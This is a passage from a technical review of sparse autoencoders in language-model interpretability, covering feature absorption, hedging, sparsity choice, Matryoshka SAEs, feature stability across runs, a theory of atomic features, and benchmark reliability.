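The last result may be the most damaging for SAEs trained on language, since most pairs of specific concepts rarely occur together. A feature for French poetry could include a negative amount of "Harry Potter", and nobody would think to mention that in the feature's name. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because subtracting a concept never makes the feature active more often.

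Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model, so the researchers measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE, added 64 features and continued training. An old feature that had included part of a concept should lose that part once the concept has its own feature. They compared the change in the old features with what random directions would produce, and with the change in a copy of the SAE that had trained for equally long without new features.

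Among SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was much greater in those with 4,096 or fewer, but it was still present in the largest. In one case, adding a feature for web page style sheets removed the most from a feature for "rel", a piece of code used mainly to link web pages to style sheets. The smaller SAE had partly merged these two real web programming concepts.

No dictionary size avoids both problems. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, while hedging gets worse as it shrinks. In the dog example, a dictionary with one feature partly merges "dog" and "labrador", and a dictionary with two has a "dog" feature that doesn't activate on labradors.

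### When the sparsity level is wrong

Even with enough features, an SAE can mix concepts if too few features can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created data from 50 perpendicular concepts, of which 11 were present on average, and trained SAEs with 50 features. When L0, the average number of features active per input, was set to 11, the SAE learned the concepts exactly. With L0 at 18, it learned many correctly but mixed others. With L0 at 5, every feature was a mixture.

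They then built the correct dictionary by hand and restricted it to the same L0 of 5. Its average squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. When an SAE cannot activate a feature for every concept present, it can use mixed features to reconstruct part of several concepts at once. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0, and here that comparison would rank the wrong features above the correct ones.

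This did not happen because training failed to find the best solution. In a smaller experiment with five concepts, an average of two of them present at a time, the researchers started the SAE at the correct features and set L0 to 1.8, and training moved the features away. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so some small change to the dictionary always reduces the error.

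If an SAE's L0 starts too low, correcting it later may not fully fix the learned features. In the experiment with 50 concepts, an SAE whose L0 moved gradually from 20 to 11 still learned the right features, but one that started at 2 did not fully recover.

To find the right L0 without knowing the concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how similar the features' directions were, because directions become more alike when many features include parts of the same concepts. In the artificial data, the average similarity, ignoring sign, was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and individual features were best at identifying labelled concepts near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most are too sparse.

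This is good evidence that a very low L0 causes problems, but weaker evidence that there is a single correct value. The artificial data had a true L0 because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built it in. For one Gemma layer, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. In the earlier first-letter experiments, features did best with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second. The best value also differed between letters, and rare ones such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs. So a single L0 may be too low for some concepts and too high for others, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect.

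### Training small and large dictionaries together

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the objective to protect general features. In their example, an SAE with 300 features, trained on a small model of children's stories, had one feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature was inactive on "Lily", which had its own feature.

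A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a single SAE that contains smaller ones. Its features are in a fixed order, and the first m of them must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, for several values of m:

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2$$

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features, and 𝓜 is the set of dictionary sizes. In the dog example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only "dog", and "labrador" comes later. If "dog" is inactive on a labrador, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If "dog" is active, the error is 1. Absorption still makes the full dictionary sparser, but the loss now includes the extra error it causes in the smallest dictionary.

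Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial concepts arranged in a tree. In a standard SAE, the feature for a broader concept was inactive when one of its narrower concepts was present. In the Matryoshka SAE it stayed active, and the features closely matched the true concepts. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption but a slightly larger reconstruction error, so choosing by reconstruction alone would favour the standard SAE, which had more absorption.

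The smallest dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE are too small for all the concepts, so hedging occurs in them. The "dog" feature must reconstruct labradors without a separate "labrador" feature, and tilting towards "labrador" reduces its error, as in the single-feature example. Chanin and colleagues therefore suggest giving the smaller dictionaries less weight. Absorption subtracts "labrador" from the encoder's "dog" direction, while hedging adds it, so the two effects can partly cancel. In an artificial example with one broad concept and three narrower ones, they nearly cancelled when the inner dictionary had a quarter of the full dictionary's weight.

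On Gemma, moderately reducing the weights also improved several measures of feature quality. But the researchers show that one weight cannot always balance every concept in a dictionary, and suggest learning a separate weight for each feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not guarantee that another training run will produce the same general features.

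The designer of a Matryoshka SAE still chooses the nested sizes, which influence how general the early features are. The objective favours the features that most reduce reconstruction error at each size. These are likely to be concepts that are common and strongly represented in the activations, but they may not be the general concepts a person would choose.

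## Do the same features return when the dictionary changes?

If a network represents concepts with one correct set of features, SAEs with different sizes, random seeds or training texts should agree on many of those features. Experiments in 2024 and 2025 found so much disagreement that the researchers doubted SAEs could find such a set. A theory from October 2026 explains much of the disagreement while keeping the idea of a correct set.

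### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They compared the SAEs by "stitching", which means adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checking the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the stitched SAE counts it twice.

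Testing every combination of features would take too long, so as a shortcut they called a feature new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) were new compared with the smallest. One of them responded to "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. Adding all the new features reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%.

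The other 879 features overlapped with features in the smaller SAE, so the researchers swapped them in for their counterparts. Some of these swaps replaced one broad feature with two narrower ones, which is ordinary splitting. But some features in the larger SAE resembled several features in the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

New features show that small dictionaries are incomplete, but a small dictionary could still contain part of a correct set. The second experiment is a more serious challenge. Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE, instead of on a network's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital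 E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. Leask and colleagues conclude that large SAEs often combine simpler features, that no dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what makes the "Einstein" direction distinctive may not come from these parts. A decomposition also does not show which features are more basic. In the earlier test-score example, a psychologist could describe general ability as a mixture of verbal and mathematical ability, or verbal ability as a mixture of the two rotated factors.

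### The same data with a different seed

When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the features had a close match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the language model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both produced that pairing, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

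By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which partly explains the 94% figure, since Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had an L1 penalty.

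Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature whose similarity to it was at least 0.7. They also compared several types of SAE, each with 16,384 features. The table includes JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activity threshold for each feature.

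| SAE | Active features per input | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Choosing among the TopK SAEs by reconstruction would select the one whose features return least often. But better reconstruction does not always mean less stable features, since the JumpReLU SAE explained as much variance as that TopK SAE and had fewer unstable features.

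Removing unstable features damaged the network's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were also active less often, and many responded to fragments of words. As a group, they still covered much the same directions in every run. This is similar to the rotation problem in factor analysis, where the data determine a plane but not the axes within it. In an artificial test with 100 known features, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of them in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but a feature within it reappeared in another run only about 25% of the time, while the other 80 features almost always reappeared.

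Researchers have tried several ways to make features more stable. Thomas Fel and colleagues (2025) developed archetypal SAEs for vision models. These SAEs tie each feature to reference points derived from the data, so the features depend less on the random initialization. Other methods combine several SAEs or put features in a fixed order, as Matryoshka SAEs do. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to return and trained them briefly. The resulting SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

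These methods help researchers repeat an analysis. But if a method makes dictionaries agree by restricting what they can learn, their agreement is weaker evidence that the features belong to the network.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, begin by assuming that a correct set exists. Their postulate is that a model represents every text x as

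$$f(x)=Az(x)$$

Each column of A is the direction of one of M atomic features, and z(x) gives their nonnegative activities. At most s atomic features are active in any text. The directions must also differ enough that no two sets of activities this sparse can produce the same, or nearly the same, representation.

The uniqueness theorem assumes that every combination of s atomic features occurs, with enough variation in their strengths. Any other dictionary that describes every text exactly then needs at least s active features for some texts, or at least 2s if it has fewer than M features. If it has the same size and sparsity as the atomic dictionary, it has the same features. Classical identifiability results covered only this last case.

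A smaller dictionary needs longer descriptions. For example, someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent one word for the pair. To describe a tree standing alone, they would then need that word plus another meaning "without the pavement".

Real SAEs are probably smaller than M and reconstruct texts only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Let p_i be the share of texts in which atomic feature i is active, with the most common feature first. A dictionary of size m recovers feature i if

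$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M}p_j$$

The constant C does not depend on m or M. A feature must therefore be common compared with the total frequency of all the features beyond the dictionary's size. The theorem also assumes that the SAE allows s active features, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that no feature is almost always accompanied by another. It does not require every combination of features to occur.

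If frequencies fall as 1/i², the sum is roughly 1/m, so the theorem guarantees about the first √(m/C) features. With C = 1, that is 64 features for m = 4,096 and 362 for m = 131,072, which is a smaller share of the dictionary. A larger C lowers both numbers. If frequencies fall as slowly as 1/i, the theorem guarantees almost nothing unless the dictionary is nearly as large as M. In simulations with known features, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

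Another theorem covers hierarchies, which break the rule that features must sometimes occur apart. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the two kinds of "pet". An SAE with room for one feature learns a mixture of all three. With room for two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no feature responds to all pets. With room for three, it can learn a feature for each concept. The theory therefore predicts that a general feature can disappear at middle sizes and return at larger ones.

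### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, with nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. They matched features one to one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Dictionary size | In every larger dictionary, Gemini | In every larger dictionary, Nemotron | In another run of the same size, Gemini |
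|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the features at size 4,096 persisted, meaning that they had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Far fewer should have persisted if larger dictionaries only split features into narrower ones. A smaller share persisted at size 32,768, even though those features needed matches in only two larger dictionaries. But a second run at that size matched only 54.5% of Gemini's features, so much of the disagreement may come from the random seed. Common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. For dictionaries with at least 16,384 features, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one between 80% and 92% of the time.

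Chance cannot explain these matches, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero. But the 0.7 threshold is lenient, because an equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with each of them. A "pet and dog" feature could therefore count as a match for "pet". Peng and colleagues also compared when features were active, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. At size 4,096, 59.7% of Gemini's features and 66.4% of Nemotron's persisted by this measure.

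Peng and colleagues then trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, including some built from Wikipedia and some that were not. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For comparison, they repeated the test with principal components, the directions in which each collection varies most. Pairs of collections shared at most 15% of these, and usually about 1%. This shows that not every method gives similar results on similar data, but they did not run an equivalent comparison for different dictionary sizes.

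For hierarchies of word prefixes, cities and species, they looked for the single feature that best identified each category and tested it on new examples. On average, single features identified both broad and narrow categories best in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features. The predicted loss and return appear in the results for the letter "a". The table gives the share of words with each prefix that activated Gemini's best feature for "a".

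| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

However, the two smaller SAEs allowed 32 active features per text and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every size they retested, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active features, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that most public SAEs are too sparse. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly argues that if an SAE allows fewer active features than a concept has dimensions, it cannot reconstruct the concept accurately without splitting it.

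Retraining the 4,096-feature dictionaries with more active features (128) reduced the share of features that persisted from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. The experiments with random seeds showed the same pattern for TopK SAEs.

The "Einstein" result has a different explanation under this theory. Leask and colleagues described features in a large SAE as mixtures of features in a small one, whereas Peng and colleagues describe the small dictionary's features as mixtures of the large one's. In their Gemini dictionary with 4,096 features, one feature responded to transformations in mathematics, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. They reconstructed its direction from features in the largest dictionary, which had separate features for these meanings. The larger dictionary's features look more basic here, because each has a narrower meaning and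 responds to texts that the others ignore. The "Einstein" feature might still be a mixture if its SAE allowed too few active features.

### Endless splitting or a fixed set?

Dorrell's analysis of optimal dictionaries predicts that features keep splitting as a dictionary grows, while Peng and colleagues predict that common features persist. Both can be right because they rest on different assumptions.

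| | Endless splitting | Atomic features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | An L1 penalty on total activity | A fixed limit on the number of active features |
| Dictionary size | Up to one feature per data point | Smaller than the number of atomic features |
| Data | Any finite dataset | Sums of atomic features whose strengths vary freely |
| "Dog" and "labrador" together | Never in an optimal dictionary | Both, if common enough |

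An L1 penalty favors absorption even when the dictionary has room for both "dog" and "labrador". With a fixed limit on the number of active features instead, using both adds no penalty as long as the limit is high enough.

The features recovered also depend on the data. *C²R* (2026) argues that neither an L1 penalty nor a fixed limit can tell atomic features from split ones, because both apply to one input at a time. That is true of the pet example if "pet", "cat" and "dog" always have the same strength when active, because the two combined features then reconstruct every text perfectly. If the strengths vary freely, separate features reduce the error, because "pet and cat" alone cannot reconstruct a text that is strongly about cats but only weakly about pets. Even with varied data, though, an L1 penalty would not recover nested features, because Dorrell's condition rules them out whatever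 their strengths.

The largest SAE that Peng and colleagues tested still had about 685 texts for every feature, so it was far from Dorrell's limit. The uniqueness theorem also assumes an unlimited variety of texts. It does not strictly apply to any finite collection, because a large enough dictionary can describe each text with one feature.

One could test this directly by training L1 and TopK SAEs on the same activations at increasing sizes, with enough active features, and checking how many labrador examples activate the best "dog" feature. If both theories are right, the feature should keep missing labradors in the L1 SAEs but detect them in large TopK SAEs. The existing evidence cannot settle this, because Dorrell tested an L1 SAE on GPT-2 while Peng and colleagues tested TopK SAEs on text embeddings.

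Training oversized dictionaries on artificial data with a known number of atomic features would also help. Peng and colleagues' simulations stopped when the dictionary had exactly as many features as the data, and their theorems do not cover larger dictionaries. The extra features might stay inactive, or they might start to represent combinations, in which case splitting would resume after the SAE had found the correct set.

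### Are persistent features meaningful to people?

People can often understand features that do not return. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automatic explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for identifying the texts that activated the feature, but the feature matched to it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Any one SAE therefore probably misses some concepts that people would recognise.

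Features can have convincing explanations even when the network has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Some feature explanations scored highly, but very few features returned in other runs. Checking whether features return would therefore have revealed a problem that reading the explanations would not.

Among SAEs trained on the real GPT-2, stable features were easier to explain. They were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have an explanation with a perfect score, and their explanations more often mentioned phrases or broader meanings. Stability is therefore some evidence that people will understand a feature. The tests on cities and species are more direct evidence, because people had defined those categories independently of the SAEs.

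Agreement between networks also makes it less likely that a feature is a quirk of one network. At a correlation of at least 0.7, the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries shared about 11,000 features, or 8%, including ones for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. Peng and colleagues suggest that people and language models may arrive at similar concepts because both describe the world with a few concepts at a time, but they did not test this on people.

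But a feature could return in every dictionary only because its text is common, like the news agency's closing paragraph in the earlier example. The largest Gemini dictionary has a feature for the standard note on American food labels that daily values are based on a diet of 2,000 calories. The recovery principle favours features that are common in the training texts, so an SAE may learn a feature for such a note long before it learns one for a rare disease that matters much more to a doctor.

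## Do dictionaries that reconstruct better give people more useful features?

Designers of SAEs usually try to reduce reconstruction error at a given L0, the average number of active features. They hope that a dictionary with less error will also have features that people can understand and use. Tests since 2025 only partly support this. The type of SAE with the worst reconstruction also does badly on most other tests, but among the types that reconstruct better, reconstruction poorly predicts feature quality.

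### Seven types of SAE and eight tests

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, with L0 from 20 to 1,000. The main results come from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
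| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a feature predicts when it is active |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few features identify a labelled concept, such as a profession |
| Absorption | How far other features have taken over the work of a first-letter feature |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter one fact (the country Paris is in) and leave others alone (the language spoken there) |
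| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off gender features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the features for one class harms only the classifier for that class |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biological knowledge but little else |

Loss recovered is a form of predictive fit:

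$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}}-H_0}$$

H_orig is the language model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when the reconstructions replace its activations, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0, the score is 0.975.

When L0 was below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best loss recovered. These resemble TopK SAEs but fix the average number of active features over a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. ReLU SAEs, the original type with an L1 penalty, had the worst loss recovered and also did worse than every other type on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

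Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries inside a large one, are the clearest case of worse reconstruction accompanying more useful features. They ranked fifth of the seven types on loss recovered at low L0. But for L0 between 40 and 200, they did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, five of the eight tests. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, against 72% for a BatchTopK SAE. Its absorption rate was 0.05 against 0.49, and it needed one feature per first letter on average instead of three.

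Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but they made absorption worse for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Peng and colleagues still recommend larger dictionaries, provided enough features can be active. This is compatible with the SAEBench results, where absorption fell as L0, the number of active features, rose. However, a low L0 often made features easier for people to interpret, so Karvonen and colleagues found no single L0 that was best for everything.

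### Can researchers trust the tests?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited five of the eight tests and a newer version of sparse probing. One check used 35 SAEs trained on artificial data with known features, plus a perfect dictionary built from those features. With ten features switched off, the perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 switched off, SAEs that matched the true features better tended to get lower SCR scores (rank correlation −0.64). TPP scores with ten features switched off had almost no correlation with how well an SAE matched the true features.

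Chanin advises researchers to stop using both tests, which removes two of the five on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. Their advantage on absorption is harder to dismiss because the gap between 0.05 and 0.49 is very large. The audit left that test out because it looks for one specific fault. Sparse probing did fairly well in the audit, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on concepts that the dictionaries had room for.

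The audit also suggests why reconstruction error remains popular. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On the other 27, which version scored best often depended on the seed.

But a precise reconstruction score can still fail to distinguish SAEs that recover many of the true features from SAEs that recover few. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. They trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common.

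### How language models score features

An SAE has too many features for people to examine one by one, so researchers use language models to examine them. In SAEBench, GPT-4o-mini reads texts that activate a feature, with the active words marked, and writes a short description. A judge model then receives the description and 14 unmarked texts: two that activate the feature most strongly, two that activate it to varying degrees, and ten chosen at random. The judge predicts which texts activate the feature, and the feature's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

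A judge that called every text inactive would score about 0.71, since ten of the 14 texts are random. The Gemma SAE scored 0.84 in Chanin's repeated tests, only about 0.13 above that baseline.

Other versions require more detailed judgments. In "fuzzing", the judge sees texts with certain words marked and decides whether the feature is really active on those words. In "simulation", the most expensive method, a model predicts the feature's activity on each word, and researchers correlate the predictions with its real activity.

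Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work finding that language models' judgements in such tests correlate with people's. But a high score means only that the description predicts the feature's activity in the test. A feature for one common word is easy to describe. A "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short" would lose few points, because few of the test texts would depend on that word.

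### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a network has to learn anything for its features to score well. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, even if the word had appeared before.

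In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

A random network still responds consistently to each word, so an SAE can find features for individual words. One such feature responded to "small" and another to "tasks". In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of words, which suggests that they represented more abstract concepts. Random networks showed no such trend, and the average scores did not reveal this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the network learned, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks.

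Karvonen and colleagues responded with a similar comparison on Pythia 1B. SAEs trained on the finished network did much better on sparse probing and SCR than SAEs trained on the same network with its initial random weights, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. Tests with labelled concepts can therefore detect a difference that barely shows up in explanation scores. The random network's SAEs scored higher on TPP, but they consider that comparison misleading because classifiers trained on the random network were less accurate to begin with.

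Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and restricted the SAE. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

This is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Fixing the directions completely lowered explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of SAE, and lowered RAVEL scores from about 0.73 to about 0.60 in another. In at least one comparison, however, the sparse probing score was the same as for an ordinary SAE (0.70). With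 tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a labelled concept by chance.

### Detecting known concepts and discovering new ones

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features help in a practical task, training classifiers to detect concepts in a network's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then measured its performance on new examples. They then repeated this with classifiers based on 16 or 128 SAE features added to the five methods.

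With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE classifiers among the options slightly lowered average performance on new examples. The researchers expected SAEs to help more when there were few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, but found no average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the new examples differed systematically from the training data, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

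One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" when the language changed in the new examples. One of the eight features the classifier used supposedly responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved performance slightly.

Among the SAE classifiers, dictionary size mattered little, and a higher L0 helped. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features cannot contain information that the activations lack. They can help only by making the information in the activations easier to find, which matters less when a classifier can learn from labelled examples.

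Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in a 2025 paper that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. This is a good defence, because all 113 tasks came with labels. A researcher who does not yet know what to look for has no labels, but a list of features might suggest a concept. Absorption also does less harm in discovery. A "dog" feature that misses labradors can still suggest the concept of dogs to a researcher, who can then label examples and train an ordinary classifier.

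Using SAEs for discovery also has problems, though. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, the SAEs missed most of the rare features, and researchers are probably least likely to already know about rare concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tried using SAE features to find spurious patterns and labelling errors in datasets, which is closer to discovery. The features looked promising at first, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

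### Would a different measure of fit help?

*Interpretability as Compression* proposed in 2024 that researchers choose dictionaries by description length. For each active feature, the code must record which feature it is and how active it is. With m features in the dictionary and b bits for each activity, one input takes about

$$L_0\,(\log_2 m+b)$$

bits. With 65 active features, a dictionary of 25,000 and 7 bits per activity, this gives the 1,405 bits in the paper's GPT-2 example. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active feature, so it shortens the code only if L0 falls to about 62 without increasing the error.

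On images of handwritten digits, the dictionary that gave the shortest descriptions had features for substantial line segments. Dictionaries of whole memorised digits or tiny fragments gave longer ones. This result is sensible, but these images are much simpler data than a language model's activations.

The dictionary also takes up space, though this matters less as the dataset grows. At 7 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary needs about 134 million bits, which is 1.3 bits per input when spread over 100 million inputs. As with BIC, more data can justify more units.

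End-to-end training changes what the SAE must fit. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced a network's activations with the SAE's output and ran the rest of the network. They then trained the SAE to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y)+\phi\sum_i z_i$$

Here y is the network's normal prediction for the next word, ŷ is its prediction with the SAE in place, and KL measures the difference between them. The second term is the usual L1 penalty, and φ sets its strength. An SAE trained this way doesn't have to reconstruct parts of the activation that don't affect the prediction. Another version was also trained to reproduce the activations in later layers. The table compares three SAEs for GPT-2 small.

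| Training | Active features per input | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both end-to-end SAEs needed far fewer active features than ordinary SAEs for a similar or smaller loss. Their features also pointed in more distinct directions, which Braun and colleagues treat as a sign of less splitting. But the purely end-to-end SAE's features varied with the random seed. It also changed the activations in later layers considerably, so the network may have reached its predictions differently. The version that also matched later layers largely avoided these changes, and automated scores suggested that its features were at least as interpretable as ordinary ones. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

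Neither approach appears to have become standard. The SAEBench team explored a description-length test but did not include it among the benchmark's eight tests. Peng and colleagues' 2026 theory still compares dictionaries by their size and the number of active features they need, the same two quantities that determine code length. Adam Karvonen reported in 2025 that a short period of end-to-end training after ordinary training gives much of the improvement in prediction loss, but with mixed results on SAEBench's tests of labelled concepts. For their 2026 studies, Korznikov and colleagues and Chanin trained all their SAEs to reconstruct activations.

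Both approaches can still favour absorption, because it reduces the number of active features while leaving the reconstruction, and therefore the network's predictions, unchanged.
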